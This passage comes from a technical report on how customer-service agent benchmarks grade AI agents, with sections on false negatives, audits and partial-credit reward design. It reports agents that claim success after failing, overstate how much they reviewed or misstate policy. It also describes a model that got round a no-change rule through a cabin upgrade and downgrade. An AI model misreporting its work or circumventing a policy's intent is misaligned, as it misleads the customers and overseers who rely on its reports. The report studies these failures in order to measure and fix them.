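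Three of the six gates in that study concern the truth of what the agent says. The table shows the percentage of all runs, rewarded or not, in which the judge model found no error. The first figure in each cell is for retail and the second for airline.

| What the judge compared | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported data with the tools' replies | 97 / 99 | 91 / 91 | 59 / 45 |
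| Statements about rules with the policy | 83 / 88 | 80 / 81 | 66 / 49 |
| Claimed actions with actual tool calls | 99 / 93 | 97 / 96 | 93 / 79 |

GPT-5 and Kimi rarely misreported data but misdescribed the rules in 12–20% of runs. Checking for required figures would miss most of those errors, since an agent can make up an exception to a cancellation rule without mentioning a number.

Checking the agent's statements against the tools' replies can still let a false one through. *No Trace, No Claim* (2026) describes a query with 343 matching rows, of which the tool returned 100. The tool's reply included the full count and marked the result as truncated, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ignored both fields and reported "100 reachable accounts". A check that counted the returned rows would accept this answer. To reject it, the check has to use the full count in the reply or query the database.

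### Comparing claims of success with the record

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents that fail a task tell the customer they succeeded. It used 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight models. For the 1,730 runs that failed, a program searched the agent's closing message for phrases used to claim completion, such as "has been processed", and for phrases used to admit failure or hand the customer over to a human.

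| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

By this measure, 616 runs, or about 6% of the total, ended with an unfounded claim of success. The share of failed runs that ended this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani calls these cases "false success", but they aren't false positives, because the benchmark correctly scored them as failures.

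Human readers agreed with the program's labels in 91.5% of 200 sampled runs. But the program compares the wording of a message with the run's overall score, not each claim with the record it concerns, so it can count a true claim as false when the run failed for another reason. For example, if the agent that answered $708 closed with "Your reservation has been cancelled", the program would count a false claim, even though the agent had made the cancellation. The true rate of false claims in closing messages may therefore be lower than the measured rate.

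The telecom rate may be low because customers there can check what the agent tells them. They have tools to test the phone, whereas airline customers have to rely on what the agent says. Only one domain gave customers such tools, so Advani couldn't separate this explanation from other differences between the domains.

AppWorld allows a cleaner comparison because its agents record "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. Those runs came from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished, because a status that never varies gives no information about the outcome.

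State checks can't verify an agent's claims about what it has read. If an agent says "I've checked all your orders and none can be returned", the records are the same whether or not it looked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied such claims by asking 12 models to review sets of documents or code and report how they had scoped the review. A program then used the tool record to work out which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had received even one line unique to it.

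The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. These rates may not carry over to customer service, where an agent usually needs only a few records, but the same method would work there. For example, a program could compare a claim about "all your orders" with the orders the agent looked up.

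Some false reports are based on a step that succeeded. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its code and reported "Done", although the requested pull request tracked a different branch. A service agent makes a similar mistake if it treats a successful refund call as proof that the money has reached the customer's card.

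τ-bench's reward does nothing to discourage a false report after a failed action, because a failed database check makes the reward 0 whatever the agent says. An agent that admits the refund failed and one that promises the money by Friday get the same score. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) makes the same criticism of tool-use benchmarks generally, which score an invented result and an honest report of failure alike if both lead to a wrong answer.

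Asking the simulated customer for a satisfaction rating may not help either, because a customer who can't inspect the database may be happier with a false promise than with an honest apology. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* uses such a rating as part of its training reward, along with a judge model's score for each turn.

Agents can report failures more honestly when their instructions or setup require it. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on tasks that a failure made impossible to complete. The models falsely reported success in 22.8% of cases at baseline, 9.3% in a condition that called for transparency, and 0.8% under a stricter "evidence contract". The experiment had no matching tasks where the tools worked, so it doesn't show whether the models would also report failures that hadn't happened. A training set would need both kinds of task, because otherwise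 a model could earn the honesty reward by always reporting failure.

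## Correct work marked as failure

False negatives in state checks have four main causes, and the published τ-bench tasks contain examples of each.

### Four causes

The examples in this table come from the task-by-task corrections that Cuadron and colleagues published with their study of write actions.

| Cause | Task | What the answer key requires | What a correct agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
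| Valid alternative end state | Book the second-cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco | Flights HAT235 and HAT268 | Book HAT069 and HAT258, which fit the request equally well |
| Underspecified request | Charge "the credit card" of a customer who has two | One particular card | Charge the other card |
| Wrong reference solution | Handle a complaint about a delayed flight | A $150 certificate | Refuse the certificate, as the policy requires |
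| Irrelevant field | Cancel a camera order | The reason "ordered by mistake" | Enter the reason "no longer needed" |

The flight request allows two good outcomes, but the answer key contains only one. If the customer in the credit card task names each card half the time, even a perfect agent passes only half its attempts, and its chance of passing five in a row is 1 in 32. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions to be underspecified, although many of these gaps may rarely affect the result.

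A wrong reference solution does more damage because it also rewards the wrong behaviour. The airline's policy allows a certificate for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and this customer wanted neither. The task therefore fails an agent that follows the policy and passes one that gives the customer $150. In another retail task, the reference solution exchanges item 8069050545 in Mei Davis's order, #W2890441, for itself, although the shop's policy requires an exchange to be for a different version of the product. Required text can be wrong too, as the "1628" case showed.

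The camera order ends up cancelled whichever reason the agent enters, but a whole-database match compares the reason as well. Vaghasiya and colleagues found the same problem in version 4 of BFCL. Some runs failed because of punctuation, and others because the check compared entire records when only a few fields mattered to the task.

### Upgrading the cabin to change the flight

It isn't always clear whether an unexpected solution is correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a disputed case from the airline domain of τ²-bench. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the answer key for certain tasks expects the agent to refuse them. Opus 4.5 instead found two ways to give customers the flights they wanted:

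- It cancelled the reservation and booked a new one with the desired dates, reasoning that this wasn't a modification.
- It upgraded the customer from basic economy to a higher cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flights, which the policy allows for every cabin except basic economy. Sometimes it moved the customer back to a cheaper cabin afterwards.

The model did this without being told to look for loopholes, and so did several versions of it from different points in training. Its written reasoning often expressed sympathy, for example with a customer who had to reschedule after a death in the family. These runs lowered its score.

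The model seems to have found a solution that the task's author missed. Every step complied with the written policy, and the customer paid the fare difference for a more flexible ticket, so the airline arguably lost nothing when the customer used that flexibility. The benchmark's answer keys use similar methods in other tasks. In one, the original key cancels a reservation and books a new one, which Cuadron and colleagues describe as the proper course when the agent can't modify a basic economy ticket. In another, they summarise the rule as upgrading to economy before changing the flight, and their corrected key accepts that sequence. An agent has little reason to infer that the policy prohibits a method that other tasks require.

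The opposing argument is that the model defeated the purpose of the rule. If an agent can avoid a ban on changes by taking two permitted steps in the right order, the ban restricts only customers whose agent doesn't think of doing so. The optional downgrade is the hardest part to defend, because it leaves the customer with a basic economy ticket on different flights, which is what the policy rules out. The temporary upgrade then serves only to get around the rule. Anthropic takes this view of the policy's intent and describes the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. A business might also want its agents to ask before using such a workaround for every sympathetic customer.

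The final cabin is a reasonable basis for choosing between the two readings. The first is stronger if the customer stays in economy and has paid for it, and the second is stronger if the agent restores the basic economy fare. A program could therefore accept changed flights only when the final reservation is no longer basic economy. Comparing the result with an untouched database marks both outcomes as failures.

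Anthropic tried a different remedy and rewrote the policy. When the new wording said the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that it had been following the text as written and would accept a clear prohibition. The new wording also removes the dispute, because it makes refusal the only compliant answer. Anthropic advises against using the airline domain to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy.

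It also scored its models on a version of the domain in which it had fixed the loopholes and several other faults in the tasks and grading.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 70.1% | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Airline, corrected | 87.8% | 77.4% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied at 70% on the original tasks. After the corrections, they were more than 10 points apart, and Opus 4.1 went from 7 points behind Sonnet 4.5 to roughly level with it. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it corrected the test and then reported its own models' scores, but it submitted the corrections to Sierra, where others could inspect them. The original tie also fits an independent estimate by Cuadron and colleagues, who had calculated that faulty tasks capped airline scores at roughly 70% and retail scores at around 92%.

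### Audits of the customer-service tasks

In the audit that uncovered the "1628" error, three experts employed by Vaghasiya and colleagues spent 89 hours reviewing 496 tasks from four benchmarks. In τ²-bench, they disputed 11 of 112 verdicts on runs by the model Kimi-K2.6, of which eight were false negatives and three were false positives. In BFCL v4, they disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts on MiniMax-M2.7.

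The audit doesn't divide the 40 BFCL errors into false negatives and false positives, but it does give details for a sample of 50 conversations, 25 of which failed. Twenty of those failures came from a difference between the final state and the expected one. Some of these agents had omitted a required action, while others had done the task and were failed for an irrelevant difference, so the benchmark's error label doesn't distinguish these cases.

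Cuadron and colleagues read all 165 τ-bench tasks and published a corrected set, *τ-Bench Verified*. It changes the answer keys of 24 airline and 18 retail tasks and adds detail to many instructions. They then tested three models on both versions, without the safeguards from their other experiments.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
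| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first in the airline domain. Some of its gain may reflect easier tasks rather than fewer false negatives, since more detailed instructions can make a task easier. But the change in ranking suggests that the faults had lowered some models' scores more than others.

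The number of corrected keys is also a poor measure of the number of wrong verdicts. About eight of the 18 retail corrections only allow the same writes in another order, or remove a lookup or a calculation. τ-bench compares databases, so none of these changes could turn a failure into a success. At least one correction is questionable. In an airline task, the customer claims that someone has already approved a cancellation by phone. The original key contains only lookups, so the agent should leave the reservation alone, but the corrected key adds the cancellation. Unless the agent can confirm the approval, the corrected key rewards it for believing an unproven claim.

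A group led by Princeton researchers reached a similar total for the airline domain by a different route. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) started with the recorded runs of 13 agents. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and for tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. From these patterns they wrote a set of instructions for two judge models, which read failed runs and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50:

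- In nine tasks, the answer key contradicted the policy.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading code was wrong. In two of these, a mismatch of data types made the grader reject correct actions.

Excluding the 25 tasks raised the average pass^5, the chance of solving a task five times in a row, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average nearly doubled almost entirely because the exclusion halved the number of tasks while removing very few successes, so the increase is not evidence of much hidden ability. Across all 50 tasks, 20.8% amounts to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% of the remaining 25 amounts to 10. The excluded tasks had therefore contributed only 0.4, an average pass^5 of about 1.6%. Faulty tasks would be expected to have such a low figure, but it is also partly a result of the researchers starting their search with tasks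 that agents rarely passed, so the main evidence that the tasks are faulty is the hand check.

Princeton's public leaderboard excludes 24 tasks rather than 25. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on its *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the one for the remaining 26.

Sierra has since repaired the tasks instead of dropping them. It reports more than 75 fixes in τ³-bench, based on the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues, and says it removed incorrect expected actions, clarified instructions and fixed impossible constraints. It also credits outside contributors, including Anthropic. Results from before and after these fixes aren't comparable.

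### An audit of computer-use agents

The problem also occurs outside mock services with tools. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop programs through the screen. Two judge models labelled every run, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed. For the other 46, the researchers used the label the models had agreed on.

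They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task and the checker rejected its work. In the other seven, the task was impossible or the environment had broken down.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
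| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena (ServiceNow) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed the five posts among the top ten that recommended a single book, but the checker rejected the answer. An OSWorld task required agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench's failures came from the live web, where agents ran into a search engine that had stopped working or a CAPTCHA.

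Of the five benchmarks, WorkArena is the closest to the environments in this report, because a program checks particular fields in business records. It had no errors in 24 runs, which is encouraging for that kind of check, but 24 runs are too few to establish that errors are rare. The 95% interval for the error rate extends to about 14%, close to the average for all five benchmarks.

The labels are uncertain. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of verdicts labelled wrong ranged from 7.7% for one judge model to 20.2% for one group of people. These runs were deliberately chosen as the harder cases, so the disagreement would probably be smaller across all 150.

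### Why the error rates aren't comparable

These percentages measure different things, so comparing them can't establish that one benchmark is twice as reliable as another.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vaghasiya and colleagues, τ²-bench | Wrong verdicts among successes and failures | 11 of 112 |
| Vaghasiya and colleagues, BFCL v4 | Wrong verdicts among successes and failures | 40 of 200 |
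| Kirgis and colleagues, airline | Faulty tasks | 25 of 50 |
| Cuadron and colleagues, airline | Tasks with corrected answer keys | 24 of 50 |
| Dong, Ma and colleagues | Wrong verdicts among failures only | 23 of 150 |

The two false-negative rates can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The eight false negatives in τ²-bench are 7% of all the verdicts the experts reviewed, while the 16 in the computer-use audit are 11% of failures. If Kimi-K2.6 had failed 30 of its 112 tasks, for example, the eight false negatives would be 27% of its failures, and τ²-bench would look much worse than the computer-use benchmarks instead of somewhat better. The computer-use audit also can't detect false positives, since it examined no successful runs.

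A faulty task does not always produce a wrong verdict. If the customer in the credit card task names the expected card, a correct agent passes, and the verdict is right. But a task with a wrong reference solution may fail every correct agent on every attempt. Half of the airline tasks can therefore be faulty without half of the verdicts being wrong.

How often checks reject correct work also depends on the agent. Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, and had experts review six models' runs on the same 70 tasks. Its checks rejected none of the 66 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the experts considered successful, but they rejected 6 of 64 by GPT-4o-mini and 4 of 41 by Llama 3.1 8B. The audits of τ²-bench and BFCL each covered a single model, so they can't show how often the same checks would reject another model's correct work.

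Auditors also apply different standards. Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of faulty airline tasks with that of Cuadron and colleagues. The two groups agreed that 20 tasks were faulty and 21 were not, but disagreed about the other nine. Such differences can arise in cases like the cabin upgrade, which one auditor may count as a false negative and another as a justified failure.

### The cost in training

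Suppose eight rollouts of the New York to San Francisco task all book a suitable flight. Six choose the pair in the answer key, and two choose the other pair and score 0. Each success then has an advantage of √(2/6) ≈ +0.58, and each failure has an advantage of −√(6/2) ≈ −1.73. Training therefore discourages each of the two bookings marked as failures three times as strongly as it encourages each of the other six. Accurate scoring would have given all eight the same reward and favoured neither pair.

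The penalty for choosing the alternative grows as fewer rollouts choose it. When only one rollout in eight does, that rollout gets −2.65. Eventually none do, and the model has learned to prefer one pair of flights with no basis in the request.

The same thing happens when some rollouts actually fail. Suppose three book the expected flights, two book the valid alternative, and three book a flight on the wrong date.

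| Rollouts | Advantage with accurate scoring | Advantage with one accepted end state |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the expected flights | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| Two with the valid alternative | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| Three on the wrong date | −1.29 | −0.77 |

The two valid bookings now receive the same penalty as the wrong date, and the penalty for the wrong date has shrunk.

Learning to prefer one equivalent flight over another does little harm, but the same calculation has worse consequences for the delay complaint. If six rollouts issue the forbidden $150 certificate and two refuse it, the two that followed the policy each get an advantage of −1.73. A model trained on many answer keys with this error would learn to compensate customers who complain.

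An underspecified request produces an error that is closer to random, because the simulated customer chooses the card, so the error mostly cancels out over many groups. But if the agent can influence the choice, for example by suggesting a card, the model could learn to propose whichever card the keys usually contain, such as the first one in the profile. Ambiguous tasks are also hard to filter out by success rate, because a task that a model passes half the time looks usefully difficult even when the model handles it perfectly.

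### Near the ceiling

Grading errors matter more as agents improve. A few false negatives add little to the recorded failures of an agent that fails half its tasks, but they can make up most of the recorded failures of one that hardly ever fails. The table assumes that a check wrongly rejects 7% of correct runs and never accepts a wrong one. The 7% is in line with the eight false negatives in 112 τ²-bench verdicts, though a given model's true rate may differ.

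| Tasks done correctly | Recorded score | Real failures | False negatives | False negatives as a share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.5% | 50% | 3.5% | 7% |
| 80% | 74.4% | 20% | 5.6% | 22% |
| 95% | 88.4% | 5% | 6.7% | 57% |
| 99% | 92.1% | 1% | 6.9% | 87% |

Between the last two rows, the agent eliminates four-fifths of its real failures, but its recorded score rises by less than 4 points. Another agent that gains 4 points by happening to choose the same solutions as the answer keys would look equally improved.

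LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the leader in the retail domain with 91.9%, almost exactly the 92% ceiling given by Cuadron and colleagues. If that score comes from the uncorrected tasks, the benchmark can no longer measure improvement among the top models.

Airline scores are lower but remarkably close together. As of 20 November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* showed GPT-5.1 in the lead with 80.0%. OpenRouter, which routes requests to models from many companies, uses the benchmark to compare the companies that host a model, and says it isn't assessing the models' capability. Another snapshot of the rankings, the *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, has these results:

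| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.9% | $0.92 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 79.3% | $0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79.2% | $0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | $0.48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7% | $0.50 |

The models differ thirtyfold in price but by only 1.2 points in score, which is less than one task in a domain of 50. A likely explanation is that they all fail the same tasks because of the answer keys, the simulated customer or some other feature of the test. Such different models are unlikely to have the same ability, and Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, scored 87.8% on Anthropic's corrected tasks. Checking this explanation would require a comparison of the models' failed runs, which the rankings don't provide.

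A high score limits how often a check can have marked correct work as failure. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* gives Claude Opus 4.6 99.3% and GPT-5.4 98.9%, so at most 0.7% of Opus 4.6's attempts in the telecom domain were correct but marked as failures. This domain's checks test conditions instead of requiring one exact database. Some of the recorded successes could still be undeserved, because the checks would pass an agent that added data to a suspended line.

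### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make the instructions more specific. An author can give the last four digits of the card, or state in the policy that the agent must refuse every way of changing the flight, direct or indirect. The task then has one correct outcome, and the existing check works. But this makes the tasks less realistic. Real customers do say "the credit card", and an agent that only meets customers who specify everything gets no practice in asking which card they mean. Authors can preserve that practice by giving the simulated customer the card number and telling it to reveal the number only when asked. Each rewritten instruction also needs new trial conversations, because the author may have missed another ambiguity.

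A task can list several accepted end states without changing the request. The corrected key for the San Francisco flight accepts two pairs of flights and either zero or two checked bags. If the bags and flights can vary independently, there are 2 × 2 = 4 acceptable databases, and each further choice multiplies the number. Checking each extra solution takes little computation, since the program only has to replay it and compare one more hash. The main burden is the author's time, and the list still excludes any good solution that nobody thought of.

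Each outcome added to the list also risks a false positive. For one booking, Cuadron and colleagues accept either no bags or three free ones. If the customer never mentioned luggage, three bags are an unrequested change, even if they are free. A task author who adds every outcome that seems harmless can gradually stop testing whether the agent did what the customer asked.

Conditions can accept solutions that nobody listed. For the flight, a program could require a one-way economy booking at the second-lowest available price, for the right passenger and on the right card. For the camera, it could require a cancelled order with any permitted reason. The conditions also need a closed-world rule to catch side effects.

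Conditions can also be too strict. Tool-Veritas relies mainly on them, with a judge model for qualities such as clear communication. Its verdicts differed from the experts' in 19 of 420 runs, all of which the experts had accepted. Only two runs passed the conditions and then failed the judge model's check, so the conditions must have caused at least 17 of the errors. Experts would need to identify which conditions were wrong before anyone could loosen them safely.

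Log review finds mistakes that no author anticipated, because someone reads what the agent did. At the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit, about 11 minutes a task, reviewing one run of each of τ-bench's 165 original tasks would take around 30 hours. That is practical for a benchmark that many companies use to compare models, and everyone who runs it afterwards benefits from the corrections. Training produces too many rollouts to review them all, so a developer can check only a sample.

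Judge models can narrow the search for faulty tasks, but only modestly. Kirgis and colleagues tested two of them on the 50 airline tasks, 25 of which the researchers considered faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. A person would still have had to read about two-thirds of the tasks to discard the false alarms. The comparison may also overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers' own review started from an automated set of labels.

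Such a review needs complete records. In the computer-use audit, one judge model found 14 correct runs that had been marked as failures when it had the screenshots, but only 8 without them. The other judge model's count fell from 10 to 6. For a mock service, the equivalent of the screenshots would be every tool reply and the contents of the database before and after the run.

Comparing agents' results takes less effort and helps reviewers choose what to read. Tasks that strong models fail more often than weak ones deserve attention first, since a capable model is more likely to find a solution that the task's author missed. Reviewers should also read some successes. If they correct only the failures, every correction raises the score, and an answer key that rewards the wrong behaviour can go unnoticed as long as the agents keep matching it.

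## Partial credit

When all eight rollouts of a hard task fail, the model learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward, even if one of them made four of the five required changes. Partial credit gives unfinished attempts different scores, so the trainer can still compare them. But it can also reward the wrong behaviour, because a partly completed task sometimes leaves the customer worse off than if the agent had changed nothing.

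### Groups without a success

If an agent completes a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that 66% of groups of eight contain no success when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%. Success rates quickly fall this low as tasks get longer, because the chances of getting each step right multiply, as *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) points out. An agent that gets each of five steps right 60% of the time completes the task in 8% of its attempts, and about half of its groups of eight contain no success.

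In AWM, 24% to 28% of tasks were never solved. Partial credit could make some of them useful for training, but not those blocked by a fault in the environment. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, trained on retail tasks in the style of τ²-bench and found that without partial credit, 38% of the tasks would have given every rollout the same reward. That figure may include tasks that every rollout solved. *T1* (2026) describes training on long command-line tasks. The developers began with a binary reward, but complete successes were too rare to learn from, so they switched to rewarding the number of assertions satisfied.

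### Five ways to grade one task

Suppose Ana has moved house and wants a courier to collect her kettle and mugs. The task has five steps, each of which changes one record:

1. Change her address to 9 Oak Road.
2. Mark order 1001 as returned.
3. Book a courier for the order.
4. Refund $56.
5. Open a support ticket.

One agent completes the first four steps and forgets the ticket. Another does the same but also changes Ben's address.

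The simplest grade is the share of assertions that hold. In Agent-Diff, Pysklo and colleagues multiply it by a factor that is 1 if the agent caused no side effects and 0 otherwise:

score = clean × (assertions satisfied / assertions)

*StateForge* lowers the score when the agent causes a side effect, rather than setting it to zero. Its reward is M / (N + U), where N is the number of required changes, M is the number the agent made correctly, and U is the size of any unexpected changes. This reward makes up 90% of the total used in training, and a score for well-formed tool calls makes up the rest.

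Milestones can have different weights, so that a refund counts for more than a ticket. The score is the sum of the weights of the milestones reached. In the example below, the refund has a weight of 0.3, the ticket 0.1, and the other milestones 0.2 each.

In AWM, Wang and colleagues give a reward of 1.0 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. The partial reward is the same after one step as after four. A malformed tool call ends the rollout with a reward of −1.0.

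Rewards can also come at each turn. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, first gave 1.0 for a call that matched a reference action, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other write. In one version of their method, the credit for turn k also includes later rewards, each discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn:

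credit(k) = r(k) + 0.9 × r(k+1) + 0.81 × r(k+2) + …

The final outcome, 1 or 0, enters the sum as one last reward. The trainer then compares these sums across rollouts.

| Method | First four steps | First four steps, Ben's address changed |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Share of assertions, zero for side effects | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0 |
| Share of changes, reduced for side effects | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/(5 + 1) = 0.67 |
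| Weighted milestones | 0.9 | 0.9 unless forbidden |
| Fixed partial reward | 0.1 | 0.1 or 0, as the judge model decides |
| Turn rewards, credit for the first of four writes | 3.44 | 3.50 |

With these turn rewards, the agent gains reward by changing Ben's address, because any write earns at least 0.1. Modecrua and colleagues later changed that value to −0.1, which would lower the credit to 3.37.

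With partial credit, the model can still learn from a group with no successful rollouts. Suppose one rollout scores 0.8, two score 0.4 and five score 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the advantages are +2.12, +0.71 and −0.71.

A graded score can also change which agent looks better. On Agent-Diff, Grok 4.1 Fast scores 74.9 and Gemini 3 Flash 73.8, but Grok passes 52% of tasks and Gemini 67%. Grok evidently leaves more tasks nearly finished. The overall score also gives more weight to tasks with more assertions, because it is the share of all assertions in the benchmark that the agent satisfies.

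### The half-finished rebooking

A customer has a ticket for Friday and asks to fly on Saturday instead. The check requires that the Friday ticket is cancelled and that a Saturday ticket exists. An agent that only cancels the Friday ticket meets one of the two conditions and scores 0.5, but leaves the customer with no flight. An agent that does nothing scores 0, even though the customer still has a ticket she can use.

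A closed-world rule doesn't help, because the task calls for the cancellation. If seven rollouts do nothing and one only cancels, the one that cancels gets an advantage of +2.65. When no rollout succeeds, making the partial credit smaller doesn't change that advantage, as with AWM's reward of 0.1.

An unfinished end state should score higher than the initial state only if the customer would prefer it. Counting completed conditions without considering what the customer is left with is therefore a mistake. For the rebooking, one remedy is to give credit only when both the cancellation and the new booking are complete. Another is to give credit for the cancellation only once the customer has another flight.

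| End state | Share of conditions | Indivisible pair | Booking as prerequisite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday cancelled, nothing booked | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturday booked, Friday kept | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saturday booked, Friday cancelled | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hu and colleagues account for prerequisites by capping each milestone's score at the lowest score of anything it depends on. This would also help with Ana's courier. If the assertion tests only that a pickup exists, an agent that skips the address change but completes the other four steps scores 0.8, although the courier will go to her old house. If the new address is a prerequisite for the pickup, the agent loses credit for both and scores 0.6.

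This rule depends only on the final state, so an agent that cancels before booking gets full credit, even though the Saturday seat could have sold out in between. The reward in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* covers this case by giving no orchestration credit to a step whose prerequisites are missing or out of order.

Partial credit should also depend on whether the agent can undo a change. A customer with two tickets has paid twice, but Sierra's airline policy lets the agent cancel the new one within 24 hours, so some credit is reasonable. A cancelled ticket may be impossible to restore. None of the three scores in the table ranks losing a ticket this way below doing nothing, which would require a negative score. AWM gives a negative reward only for malformed calls, so an agent scores lower for a formatting error than for leaving a customer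 without a flight.

Partial credit must also be small enough that finishing the task remains worthwhile. Suppose an agent can either reliably complete four of Ana's five steps or try a riskier method that completes all five 70% of the time and otherwise none. If the reward is the share of steps completed, the reliable method earns 0.8 and the riskier one averages 0.7. Hu and colleagues instead give 1 for passing plus a quarter of the progress score, so the reliable method earns 0.2 and the riskier one averages 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875. With this reward, the reliable method would earn more only if the riskier one succeeded less than 16% of the time.

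The reward in *Bench2Robust* does not always distinguish success from failure. A failed episode earns 0.3 times the share of required actions it matched, so at most 0.3. A completed episode loses 0.02 for each step beyond the twelfth, down to a minimum of 0.3. An agent that completes the task in 47 steps therefore earns the same reward as one that makes every required change but fails because it also makes an extra one.

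### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping is a way to reward progress without changing which behaviour earns the most in the end. The developer defines a potential Φ, a number for each state that estimates how close it is to the goal. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives the standard formula for the extra reward when an action moves the environment from state s to state s′:

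F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1, the agent gains reward equal to any rise in potential and loses reward equal to any fall. In finite episodes, the potential must also return to zero at the end.

In Ana's task, let the potential Φ be the share of steps completed. An agent that stops after four steps collects 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and loses 0.8 when the episode ends, for a total of 0. An agent that finishes collects 1, loses 1 and receives the ordinary reward of 1. *HarnessMDP* (2026) gives the general result that shaping shifts the expected total of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, so the best policy stays the best. This holds even for a poorly chosen potential. If Φ wrongly gave 0.5 for cancelling the Friday flight, the agent would lose that 0.5 at the end of the episode.

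Other bonuses lack this guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which course of action the agent prefers. A bonus at every step is worse, because it can favour long episodes.

Because of this guarantee, proper shaping has no effect on GRPO when each rollout receives a single total reward. All eight rollouts start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the mean removes it. If all eight fail, their advantages are still zero. Shaping can help only if the trainer assigns different credit to different turns.

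Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential instead of returning it to zero, deliberately changing the objective. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise gives up the guarantee to make learning easier for web agents. Without that guarantee, the quality of the partial score matters again, because a score that rewards the half-finished rebooking can teach the agent to cancel and stop.

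### Binary and graded rewards in experiments

Zhao and colleagues used a binary reward, arguing that complicated rewards can discourage trial and error, while *StateForge* used a graded one. Service agents improved under both, but neither study compared its reward with the other kind.

Modecrua and colleagues did make such a comparison. They trained two models on τ-bench's airline tasks and tested them on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, four times each. They say the two sets of tasks do not overlap.

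| Reward during training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Final outcome only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| First turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
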